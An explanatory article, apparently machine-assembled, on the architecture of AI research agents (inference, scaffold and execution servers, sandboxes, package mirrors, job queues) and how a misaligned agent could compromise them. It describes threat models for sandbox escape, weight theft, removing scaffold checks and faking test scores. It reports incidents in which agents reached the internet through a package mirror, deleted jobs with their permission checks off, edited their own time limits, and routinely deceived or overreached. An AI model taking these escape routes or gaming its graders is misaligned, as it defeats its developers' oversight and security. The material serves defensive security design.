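# How autonomous AI research agents are built, and where a misaligned system could compromise them

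## What an AI research agent is and what it runs on

An AI research agent is an AI system that does part of the work of AI research, such as writing code, starting experiments and reading the results. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable models, now run large numbers of these agents on their own machines to help build their next models. This puts the agents close to the most valuable things these companies own and raises the question of what an agent could do there if it worked against its developer.

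### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the passage and runs the calculation again, building a reply one token at a time. The calculation mostly involves multiplying numbers that represent the text by a very large set of stored numbers, called the model's weights. Running the model this way is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. The weights are stored as ordinary files, so anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the same model.

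Training sets the model's weights. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, divides it into two stages. In pretraining, software adjusts the weights until the model predicts a huge body of existing text as well as it can. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Kaplan, this second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. These adjustments depend only on the score, which may not accurately reflect what the developer wanted.

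By itself, a model only returns text. A program called a scaffold turns it into an agent. Suppose a researcher wants to know why a training run keeps crashing. The scaffold sends the model the researcher's request and a description of the available actions, such as running a command or opening a file. The model's reply contains a command to open the run's log. The scaffold extracts the command, has a computer run it, adds the output to the text so far, and sends all of it back to the model. The next reply may contain a command to change a setting and restart the run. This loop continues until the model returns an answer instead of a command, or until the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost.

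The agent's memory consists of the growing text and any files it has written. Both are stored outside the model, whose weights keep no record of these exchanges. An agent is therefore spread over several pieces of software, and a large developer may well store the weights, run the scaffold and execute the agent's commands on separate computers.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study of AI that developers use only in-house, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) count a system's prompts and the databases it draws on as part of the system, along with its weights, because they strongly affect what it can do. An agent's tools and permissions matter at least as much. The same weights can run both a chatbot that only converses and an agent that can restart thousands of computing jobs.

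Developers moved quickly from chatbots to agents. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, between 2023 and 2025 the company's staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted them into a text editor. Coding agents then began to edit whole files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code themselves and handing hours of work to other agents.

### The machines underneath

A server is a computer that answers requests from other computers over a network. Its API (application programming interface) specifies the requests it accepts and the form of its replies. A scaffold typically uses an API to send text to the model and receive text back, while the weights stay on the server.

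Agents often write code that nobody reads before it runs, so developers have reason to run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. Developers usually build sandboxes with containers or virtual machines. A container packages a program with the files it needs and restricts its access to the rest of the machine. Ordinary containers on one machine share a single kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software and has its own operating system. Virtual machines on the same hardware share less with each other, which generally makes them harder to break out of, but they tend to start more slowly and use more memory than containers. These drawbacks matter to a developer that creates and discards thousands of environments.

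Training a large model takes many computers. A cluster is a group of servers on a fast network that users treat as a single pool. A researcher or an agent submits a job, and scheduling software finds machines for it. Before the cluster accepts the job, it checks a credential, which is a password, key or digital token that identifies the user and shows what they may do. A program that holds a researcher's key can generally do whatever the researcher can, whoever or whatever started it. Administrator access, the widest permission, lets its holder read almost any file on a system, install software, create accounts and often alter the logs.

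Egress is data leaving a machine or network. Developers can rarely block it entirely, because even downloading a public software library requires an outgoing request. In practice, they have to decide which destinations a machine may contact and what it may send there.

Training itself can depend on this layer, because a model that is learning to code needs containers in which to run its attempts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its research staff use agents, reports that the company discovered agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. The amount of computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rearranged their work, though part of the fall came from a two-week pause that OpenAI chose to impose on its latest models.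 A developer's agents can therefore include both the tools its staff use for research and models still in training, whose practice tasks also involve running code on the company's machines.

### The work agents do inside developers

OpenAI classified its researchers' use of agents using a scheme from the research institute Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026 most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a very small share. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

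In one example of technical help, from Anthropic, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, little more than some text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs and tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when Anthropic would normally expect two or three days. Claude needed broad permissions to do this, because an agent cannot diagnose jobs across a cluster without access to them.

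Agents run experiments too. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so it is better evidence of the trend between models than of actual savings in training.

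In a more open-ended trial, also in April 2026, Anthropic had Claude-based agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured progress as the share recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

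OpenAI calculated that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time. The figure measures hours worked, not what they produced. People also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports newer OpenAI figures, in which agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software.

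Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, though Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality. International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026) quotes the company as saying that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

Those numbers come from companies measuring themselves. The nearest thing to an outside check is an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for about 11 weeks. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of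 the change. Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The amount of agent activity matters more for security than the exact rate of acceleration. Anthropic already describes human code review as a bottleneck. Staff who cannot keep up with the finished code are very unlikely to keep up with every command the agents ran to produce it, so a developer has to rely on automated monitoring and on the limits that its machines enforce.

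### Threat models and misalignment

Whether those limits are adequate depends on what they have to stop. A threat model specifies who might do what, by which route, and to what effect. It has to be specific enough to give a defender something to check, which "AI agents are a security risk" is not. For example, an agent that repairs training jobs might use the cluster credential it was given for that task to start more agents outside the developer's monitoring, so that agents are running on the developer's machines without its knowledge. A defender could respond by limiting what the credential allows or by making the cluster refuse jobs that no monitor covers.

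A research agent starts with a valid credential and a legitimate task, as an employee does. Much of computer security instead assumes that an attacker is an outsider who must first find a way in.

The adversary in the threat models that follow is a misaligned system, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developer did not intend, whatever the cause. "Aims" here means the outcomes that the system's behaviour is organised to bring about, whether or not it has wishes or experiences.

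One way a system can be misaligned is by having hidden long-term aims. Stix and colleagues use the term "scheming" for when an AI system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. They worry in particular that a developer might unknowingly use such a system for AI research, where it could gather resources undetected.

Reward hacking is a more mundane problem, in which a system breaks the rules of a task, or defeats their purpose, to score well. In Anthropic's speed test, for example, the intended way to get a high score is to make the training code faster. A reward hack would be code that passes the correctness checks without doing the training they are meant to verify. If a grader gives such an answer full marks during reinforcement learning, the training software will make similar answers more likely. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model planning beyond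 the task.

There is more evidence of agents deceiving or overreaching to complete tasks than of agents seeking long-term power. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, draws on incidents that companies published or reported privately, and on cheating in METR's own tests. METR rated the incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its permitted scope and by what it did to avoid detection. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived or overreached to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Some broke out of sandboxes or used exploits to reach the internet. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. A system that schemed well would leave few incidents to collect, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence against scheming than it may seem. However, METR also found that agents in this period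 were much weaker at stealth than at engineering.

The two forms differ in motive. An agent that seeks a high score has little reason to keep breaking rules once it has the score, and better grading removes much of the incentive. Better grading would not change the aims of an agent with hidden long-term goals. Such an agent might pass every test honestly and act on those goals only when detection seemed unlikely.

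An agent's motive matters less for which components are exposed. Two agents in identical containers with identical credentials might break out for different reasons, one to get the answers to its task from another server and the other to find computing power that nobody watches. The same weakness in the container would let both through. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) likewise treats motive separately from means and opportunity. A developer can repair the container without first settling which kind of agent it has, which helps because the two can be hard to tell apart. An agent that lies to its user and erases evidence may have long-term plans, or it may only be hiding that it cheated on a test.

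Motive still affects which threats are likely. An agent trying to get a high score has an obvious reason to look for an answer key but little reason to copy its own weights out of the company, so a threat model for weight loss depends more on assuming the agent has long-term aims than one for sandbox escape does. But an agent that breaks into a server to find an answer key also gains access to whatever else is on that server.

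## Three separate servers: the model, the agent loop and the code it runs

The other things an intruding agent finds on a server depend on that server's job. A large developer's research agent normally relies on at least three computers: one runs the model, one runs the loop that turns the model's replies into actions, and one runs the agent's code. *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, written by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research in 2024, describes this division. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how developers can use AI systems safely even if those systems are misaligned. Shlegeris expected the three jobs to run on computers that software treats as separate, and probably on different physical machines too. He thought this was likely even at a developer that took little care over security.

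### What each server does

The inference server stores the model's weights and runs the model, which requires specialised chips such as GPUs (graphics processing units). Many services within the company share it.

The scaffold server runs the agent loop. It stores any longer-term memory and the agent's context, which is the text sent to the model at each step. It also interprets the model's replies, determines the next step and communicates with the user. Many developers call the scaffold a "harness". In OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a guide for programmers, the harness also handles approvals, activity logs and recovery from failures.

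The execution server runs the agent's commands and code in a sandbox and sends the results back to the scaffold server. It has the files, tools and software libraries the task needs.

| Server | What it holds | What it can change | Whom it contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference server | The model's weights, and each request while it is processing it | Nothing outside itself; it only returns text | The scaffold server and other internal programs that send it requests |
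| Scaffold server | The agent's instructions, context and memory, and often the safety checks on its actions | The agent's context, and which actions go ahead | The user, the inference server and the execution server |
| Execution server | The task's code, data and tools, and any credentials placed there | Files and programs in the sandbox, and whatever its credentials allow elsewhere | The scaffold server and, in fuller designs, the internet, internal tools and the inference server's API |

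The table describes a simple, correctly configured system. In this design, an agent can write code without changing the program that runs its loop or the one that runs its model. If it edits a file on the execution server, the change stays there. To alter its scaffold, it has to submit a change to the company's codebase, and the company then has to install the new version on the scaffold server.

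### One experiment, step by step

Suppose an employee asks an agent to train a small language model at two learning rates and report which works better. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. The steps below follow Shlegeris's process flow. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes much the same loop in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and supplies some of the detail.

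1. The scaffold server receives the request and creates a new agent instance to handle it.
2. The scaffold server builds the context from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the employee's request. It may add documents about the company's training code. Codex also includes a description of the sandbox's permissions and the folder in which the agent is working.
3. The inference server converts the context into tokens and runs the model. The reply contains a training script and a command to run it at the first learning rate. At this point the script is only text.
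4. The scaffold server parses the reply, which means picking out the parts that call for action. These may be code edits, commands, a question for the employee or a statement that the task is finished. A question pauses the task until the employee answers.
5. The scaffold server checks the proposed action. For example, it might ask a weaker model that the developer trusts whether the command is safe enough. Depending on the answer, it can approve the command, flag it for human review or discard it and get another.
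6. The execution server saves the script, runs it and returns the small model's test score, or an error message if the script crashed. For a larger experiment, it might submit the work to a job queue instead.
7. The scaffold server adds the result to the context and sends the longer text to the inference server. The model's next reply asks for a run at the second learning rate, which goes through the same parsing, checking and execution.
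8. The inference server returns a reply that compares the two scores and requests no further action. The scaffold server ends the loop and passes the comparison to the employee.

Bolin explains that Codex sends the whole conversation with each request, adding new material at the end, because the model keeps no record of earlier exchanges. The inference server can reuse earlier calculations for the unchanged part, which saves computing without changing the model's input. One user request can lead to hundreds of actions, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it grows too long. The scaffold therefore determines what history the model receives, and anyone who controls the scaffold can change it.

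Step 5 is a natural place for the check because the scaffold has to handle every reply before anything happens. However, the check covers the command but not everything the command sets off. A training script may run for hours, opening files and starting other programs, before the scaffold next calls the model. The sandbox has to limit what happens in the meantime.

Some actions never reach the execution server, because the scaffold server may call a search tool or another company's service directly. In Codex, the sandbox restricts only the built-in tool for running commands, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. A developer that secures only the execution server would miss these direct calls.

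This experiment also involves two sets of weights. The small model's weights are on the execution server, where the agent can copy or change them, while the agent's own weights stay on the inference server. In an experiment on the large model itself, the execution server could either send requests to the inference server's API or hold its own copy of the large model's weights. Shlegeris accepts that some research will probably need the copy but prefers the API where it is enough. Using the API avoids running another inference server and lets the shared one process many requests together. It also lets the developer monitor every request, whereas an agent or employee with the weights can by default run the model however they like.

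### "The machine the agent is running on"

The phrase "the machine an agent is running on" could mean any of the three servers. Shlegeris gives the example of his own Claude agent, whose scaffold and commands both run on his laptop while Claude's weights stay in Anthropic's datacenter. If this agent tried to steal its weights, it would have to break into Anthropic's network from outside, with no advantage over any other hacker.

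A second agent could use the same laptop only as the execution server. In OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, OpenAI runs the agent loop on its own computers, and a small program on the user's laptop receives commands, carries them out and returns the results. The laptop's owner can disconnect it but can't rewrite the agent loop, whereas the owner of a laptop running the open-source Codex program can. Even if both agents used the same model and files, different people would control the checks on their actions.

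An agent inside a developer's datacenter might run its code on the same internal network as the inference server, with fewer barriers between that code and the weights than the laptop agent has. This difference comes from where the code runs, so it would exist even if both agents used the same model.

One physical computer can also contain both the scaffold server and the execution server, kept logically separate. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs on a user's desktop computer. Its first version ran the agent loop and the code the agent runs together inside a virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop out of the virtual machine and left the code inside, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the problem.

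Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts which files and networks the agent's code can reach. But the old arrangement had the advantage that no program outside the virtual machine could grant exceptions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a program outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. A misleading prompt or a tired user's click can lead that program to run a command outside the sandbox. Moving the scaffold out of the sandbox therefore helps less if the scaffold can switch the sandbox off.

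### Why developers separate the servers

Cost is one reason to keep inference separate. An agent may spend hours waiting for a script to finish, and expensive chips reserved for that agent would sit idle. A shared inference server can use its chips for other agents' requests in the meantime. Similarly, keeping the scaffold separate lets one central service send commands to many execution servers.

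Anthropic learned some of the other reasons for the full split from an early version of its service that runs agents for customers, described in *Scaling Managed Agents*. This version kept the scaffold, the sandbox and the record of each session in a single container. It was simple to build, and the scaffold could edit files directly. But when a container failed, the session was lost. Engineers also struggled to tell a bug in the scaffold from a network fault without opening the container, which often held a customer's data.

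Every session also had to wait for a container to start, even if the agent never ran any code. After Anthropic moved the scaffold out of the container, the scaffold could call the model immediately and create a container only when the agent needed one. The median wait for the first token of a reply fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%.

The single container also held credentials for other systems alongside the code the agent ran. An attacker could steal these credentials through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an agent reads. The attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment, and could then use the credentials to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic moved the credentials out of the sandbox's reach rather than narrowing their permissions, which would have relied on guessing what Claude couldn't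 do with them. When an agent needs an outside service, a separate program now fetches the credential from secure storage and makes the request for the agent.

Anthropic used this separation to defend against outsiders, but it also protects against a misaligned system. Code in the sandbox can't read a credential that isn't there, whether an attacker or the model is trying to get it. The code can still misuse any requests that the program outside the sandbox will make for it.

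Separating the scaffold from the sandbox takes more work. In Latent Space's podcast interview *The Age of Async Agents*, Cole Murray, who created OpenInspect, an open-source system for running coding agents, says it is simpler to put the scaffold in the sandbox, where all the agent's state is in one place. He still considers the separate design better, mainly for security. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, says his company separated the two from the start. He advises customers to put only narrowly scoped credentials on the agent's machine, since the agent is free to use anything it finds there.

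### Hosted agents since 2024

Later descriptions of hosted agents, which run on a provider's computers rather than the user's, mostly match the 2024 design. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes a service in which the company runs the scaffold and customers choose where the agent's code runs. The service uses the same scaffold and infrastructure as Codex. *Architecture*, part of the service's documentation, also describes agents with no execution server. An agent that only answers questions or calls outside services may not need one.

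Pertschuk's *Run cloud agents on machines you manage* describes the same division at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Customers can run an agent's commands on their own machines, but the agent loop and inference stay in Cursor's cloud. Cognition's *Enterprise Deployment* says that Devin's "brain" likewise stays in Cognition's cloud, while the machine that runs its code can be in a separate environment dedicated to one customer. Anthropic uses "brain" to mean the model and the scaffold together. A description that uses the word this way shows that the agent's code runs separately, but not whether the scaffold and the weights share a machine.

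The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a similar design for a different purpose, testing agents that might do damage. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which AISI published in August 2025, describes the software. Inspect, AISI's testing framework, runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. It also keeps inference separate from the sandbox. AISI helped the AI evaluation company Apollo Research, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt the toolkit's sandboxes.

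AISI argues that this is more secure because Inspect initiates and explicitly allows everything that happens in the sandbox. Inspect does control the commands it sends, but a program started by one command can do things that nobody approved individually. AISI also acknowledges that a sandboxed agent might in future try to attack Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox. The boundary between the two servers can never be completely closed, because results have to travel back to the scaffold.

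Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduces Claude Code on the web, a hosted product that runs each coding session's scaffold and code together in an isolated sandbox. Sensitive credentials stay outside the sandbox, and a separate program checks each request to the code repository before attaching the real credential. This provides one of the main security benefits of a separate scaffold server without needing one. But any checks inside the sandbox still run alongside the agent's code.

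| System | Where the scaffold runs | Where the agent's code runs |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on a laptop | The laptop | The same laptop |
| OpenAI's Agents API | OpenAI's computers | A sandbox at OpenAI or a machine the customer chooses |
| Anthropic's Managed Agents | Anthropic's computers, outside the sandbox | A container at Anthropic or on the customer's infrastructure |
| Cursor's cloud agents | Cursor's cloud | A virtual machine at Cursor or the customer's machine |
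| Inspect | Outside the sandbox | The sandbox |
| Claude Code on the web | Inside the sandbox | The same sandbox |

Some newer systems divide the scaffold server's job further. Anthropic's Managed Agents store the record of each session outside the scaffold, so a replacement scaffold can read it and continue after a crash. Ma, in *What we've learned building cloud agents*, reports a similar change at Cursor. Its first cloud agents were often only about 90% reliable, but reliability rose above 99% after Cursor moved the agent loop to Temporal, software that keeps long tasks going when individual machines fail. Cursor now treats the loop, the conversation history and the machine that runs the code as separate components. An intruder on the machine running the loop wouldn't necessarily control the history, but a defender has one more component to protect.

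These are mostly products for customers, and a developer's internal research platform may differ. When a customer supplies the execution server, two organisations own the machines and have good reason to distrust each other's networks. On an internal platform, the developer owns all three servers, and its staff may open connections between them for convenience.

### Systems without the split

The 2024 prediction was right about inference but less accurate about the scaffold. In every system in the table above, the model can run on different computers from the agent's code, and large commercial models normally do. But according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), scaffolds often run in the same container as the files they work on. Cognition's *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* (2026) describes the natural first step as putting an agent designed for one computer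 into a container and connecting it to the company's code. So a careless developer will probably separate the weights but may well leave the scaffold exposed.

Sharing one machine can be reasonable for a personal agent, because the user wants it to work on local files, may be changing the scaffold at the same time, and has only one or two agents to run. It works less well with many agents or long tasks, because agents interfere with each other's files and compete for the machine's resources.

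Sakana AI, a Japanese company, used this arrangement for a research agent called the AI Scientist, which attracted attention when it edited its own code to give itself more time. Shlegeris points out that Sakana ran the agent's code directly on the scaffold's machine, a choice he calls bizarre, although it advised other users to run the code in a container. The agent once started too many processes, and another time it filled the disk and crashed the computer. With separate servers, the scaffold server could have enforced a time limit that the agent's code could not edit, and a full disk on the execution server would not necessarily have stopped the loop.

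OpenAI's system card for o1, a safety report on a model it released in 2024, describes a different setup. Shlegeris says its diagram shows a box labelled "Agent" separate from the place where the agent's commands ran. He is almost certain that this box covered both a scaffold and an inference server. On his reading, everything the agent did in the reported case happened on the execution server. People have cited both the Sakana and o1 cases as examples of AI systems modifying their own environments, but only Sakana's agent shared a machine with its own loop.

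In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024), an agent edits the function that calculates its own reward, the score used in reinforcement learning. Shlegeris argues that this couldn't happen in the same way with three separate servers, and notes that the experiment was meant as a toy example. His argument holds if the reward is calculated somewhere the agent's code can't reach. But a coding task's score often depends on running tests against the agent's work, and a developer may run those tests on the execution server. An agent that altered the tests or their output could then send a false score to the training software, even without access to the software itself.

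### Agents that edit their own scaffolds

Denying agents access to their scaffolds may also make them less useful. Partway through a task, an agent might find it needs a new tool or a better way to organise its notes. If it could edit its scaffold, it could make either change immediately.

Scaffolds need frequent changes. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers had the scaffold clear the context and start afresh. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the fix became useless overhead. An agent that could revise its own scaffold might remove outdated fixes like this sooner than its developers would.

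But many of these improvements don't require access to the scaffold server. An agent can write a new tool as an ordinary program and run it on the execution server. As models have improved, Cursor has moved some work from its scaffold to tools the agent can use. Ma explains that the scaffold used to copy the logs of failed software tests to the agent's machine, whereas the agent now has a tool for fetching them itself. Cursor also replaced fixed rules for working across several code repositories with tools that the agent can use when it chooses. The scaffold still manages some harder work, such as operating a computer through its screen, because models aren't quite ready to do this alone.

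Research on scaffolds is harder to accommodate, because an agent developing a new scaffold has to run unfinished versions of it. It could run them on the execution server and have them call the inference server's API, which keeps the experiment away from the scaffolds other agents depend on. But each test version is itself an agent loop, and it lacks the usual checks unless the developer adds them. The inference server can still monitor its requests if the developer can tell an approved experiment from an unapproved agent.

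A developer could instead let agents edit their live scaffolds and rely on the other boundaries. The weights would still be on the inference server, and risky code could still run on a separate execution server. But if the check on proposed actions were part of the scaffold, an agent could remove it. The developer would need to move that check to a machine the agent can't edit, which would restore much of the separation lost by making the scaffold editable.

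Agents can also change their scaffolds through the company's codebase, as human engineers do. Since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, it very probably writes parts of the scaffolds that later agents run on. A sandbox doesn't stop a harmful change made this way, because the company itself installs the code on the scaffold server. The company has to rely on code review and the controls on installing new versions to catch it.

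## The shared services around the agents

The company's codebase is outside the three servers, but a change to it can alter all of them. A working research environment has several more shared services like this, meaning internal systems that many agents or staff use. Shlegeris's extended version of his design for Redwood Research adds the internet and internal tools such as chat, wikis and a code repository. A large developer will usually also have a job queue, a package mirror, a store of secrets and software that manages the cluster.

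### What each service is for

The agent that compared two learning rates needs software libraries for its training script. Programmers normally download these from public collections called registries. A package mirror is an internal server that keeps copies of the libraries, so the agent's machine can install them without contacting the internet. The mirror still has to contact the registries when someone requests a library it lacks. Machines run the code it supplies, so anyone who can alter its contents can affect every machine that installs from it.

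The agent may also need to read documentation or papers on the web. Shlegeris draws one route to the internet from the execution server and another from the scaffold server. The first would be enough, because the agent could install a browser on the execution server, but a ready-made browser tool in the scaffold is probably easier. The route determines which machine's network rules apply, so a developer that cuts the execution server off from the internet still has to decide what the browser tool may fetch. The developer can also put a web cache between the agents and the internet. This is a server that fetches pages for the agents, stores copies and enforces rules about which sites they may use.

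The agent can submit larger experiments to the job queue. Shlegeris expects queues to become more common as agents take over research, because computing power will then be scarce compared with labour, and keeping the chips busy will be worth making the agents' work a little harder. A queued job runs on machines other than the agent's execution server, so the sandbox's limits apply there only if the cluster also imposes them.

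An agent with access to a queue may also be able to cancel jobs, including other people's. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the company's document, describes a case on a cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Staff found out about the sub-agents only because the jobs disappeared.

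The code repository stores the company's programs and the history of changes to them. An agent that can read it can learn how other systems work, possibly including the ones that monitor the agent, and an agent that can write to it can change what other machines run. Developers usually connect a repository to a pipeline, software that automatically tests new code and installs approved versions. The pipeline needs its own credentials to do this, so an agent that can start or edit a pipeline may be able to do more than one that can only edit the code. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes restricting access to infrastructure pipelines for this reason, and requiring several people to approve any code before it goes live.

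Chat and wikis supply background that the code lacks, such as why a team abandoned an experiment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and the codebase so that it could review the company's risk report. Read access on this scale exposes confidential plans. Write access lets an agent send requests to employees, who have permissions it lacks, and leave text that other agents will read.

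A secrets store holds passwords and keys and releases each one only to the programs and people allowed to use it. This is safer than leaving credentials in files or code. But an agent with wide access to the store effectively has the permissions of every account whose credentials it can read.

Cluster management software has the widest reach. Kubernetes, the best-known example, controls which containers run on which machines, what storage they can open and which other systems they can contact. An agent with administrator access to it could start a new container with fewer restrictions than the one it runs in. Agents that repair infrastructure need at least some of this access. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it now routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that it would have rejected the idea out of hand a year earlier.

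### Calling a model or holding its weights

Some experiments study a large model or use one as a tool, for example to grade results. The agent's code can call the model through the shared inference service, or the developer can put a copy of the weights on the execution server.

Besides recording requests, the service can identify the caller, limit how much each experiment uses and refuse any that break its rules. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls the company is building into its internal inference to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weakened safeguards.

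However, an interface that returns only text rules out a lot of AI research. Training a model further means changing its weights. Studying how it arrives at an answer means reading the intermediate numbers in its calculations and sometimes changing them to see what happens. Someone writing faster inference software has to run it on a model. Agents already do some of this work. In Anthropic's trial of weak supervisors, the experiments involved training the stronger model.

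If a developer gives an agent's code the weights and the execution server has suitable chips, the code can run the model there, outside the service's controls. Access is also harder to withdraw, because cancelling a credential for the service ends the agent's use of the model at once, while cancelling access to a file doesn't affect copies the agent has already made. In 2024 OpenAI required several people to approve access to storage that held sensitive weights, and set that access to expire. Such rules limit who can get the weights and for how long, but what happens to a copy on the execution server depends mainly on the limits around that server.

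The risk of giving an agent direct access to weights depends on which model they belong to. A small model that the agent has just trained is worth little to anyone else, while the developer's newest model may be its most valuable possession. So it makes sense to use a small or publicly available model whenever the results are likely to carry over to the newest one. Tests that only measure speed can often use random numbers in the same arrangement as the real weights. A developer could also extend the inference service so that it trains a model or reports intermediate numbers on request. This would keep the weights out of the agent's reach, but the service would have to accept more complicated requests, which are harder to check.

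### Trust boundaries and transitive paths

A trust boundary separates components that have different permissions, and the receiving side should check each request that crosses it. One such boundary is between an execution server and the job queue. The agent's code can request a job on the cluster, but it can't start the job directly.

A check at this boundary might cover who sent the request, whether the sender may make such requests, and whether this particular request is acceptable. A credential check covers only the first two, so a research agent with a valid credential would pass even if it requested a job that didn't serve its task.

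Checks at each boundary can still leave an indirect route open. Suppose the rules forbid component A from contacting component C, but allow A to contact B and B to contact C. Then there is a transitive path from A to C. The package mirror gives a simple example, in which A is the execution server, B is the mirror and C is the internet:

- Execution server → internet: **blocked**, to stop data leaving.
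- Execution server → package mirror: **allowed**, so that agents can install libraries.
- Package mirror → internet: **allowed**, so that the mirror can fetch libraries it lacks.

Together, the three rules connect the execution server to the internet through the mirror. Each rule is sensible on its own, and someone reviewing them one at a time would probably approve all three.

Whether an agent can use the mirror's internet connection depends on how much its requests control what the mirror does. If the mirror accepts only a library's name and version, and contacts only a fixed list of registries, the agent can trigger a download but can't choose where the request goes. If a careless setting or a software fault lets the agent make the mirror contact any address, the agent can reach the internet through it. The block on the execution server is then only as strong as the mirror's software,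 which its developers may never have designed as a security barrier.

The number of routes grows quickly with each step. If an agent can reach ten services and each service can contact ten other systems, there are up to 100 two-step routes. If each of those systems can contact ten more, there are up to 1,000 three-step routes. Most will be harmless, but a reviewer can't confirm this by checking only the agent's own connections.

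A transitive path can also run through stored data, for example when the pipeline installs an agent's code change on the scaffold server. The execution server doesn't connect directly to the scaffold server to make this change, so a firewall (a filter on network connections) between them would not stop it.

### OpenAI's research environment as designed

OpenAI has published two accounts of its research systems, one from before the breach of July 2026 and one from after. In the 2024 account, OpenAI said it managed research work with Kubernetes and blocked outgoing connections except to destinations on an approved list. It also said it used an extra layer of isolation around containers for some higher-risk tasks. The account is mainly about stopping people from stealing or leaking model weights and other secrets, including through compromised employee accounts. It doesn't discuss a model that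 might try to get out.

OpenAI's later technical report on the breach describes a service that supplied containers for training and evaluation. Each run had its own container with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container, so it could give two runs the same tools but different network access. It intended some workloads to run without internet or tools, and gave others limited use of a browser or packages.

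Containers were supposed to get software from internal mirrors, including one that ran JFrog's Artifactory. OpenAI expected this to reduce direct contact with the internet and make installation more reliable. For workloads that needed web content, OpenAI could add WebCache, a controlled cache that applied central rules to what they fetched. The company wanted to prevent uncontrolled outgoing traffic, keep agents away from prohibited sites and trace network activity to the model responsible.

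This design therefore had two services between the containers and the internet. WebCache was there to control web access, while Artifactory supplied software and had its own internet connection only because it needed one to do so. WebCache's rules did not apply to requests that went through Artifactory, and agents used that route to reach the internet in July 2026.

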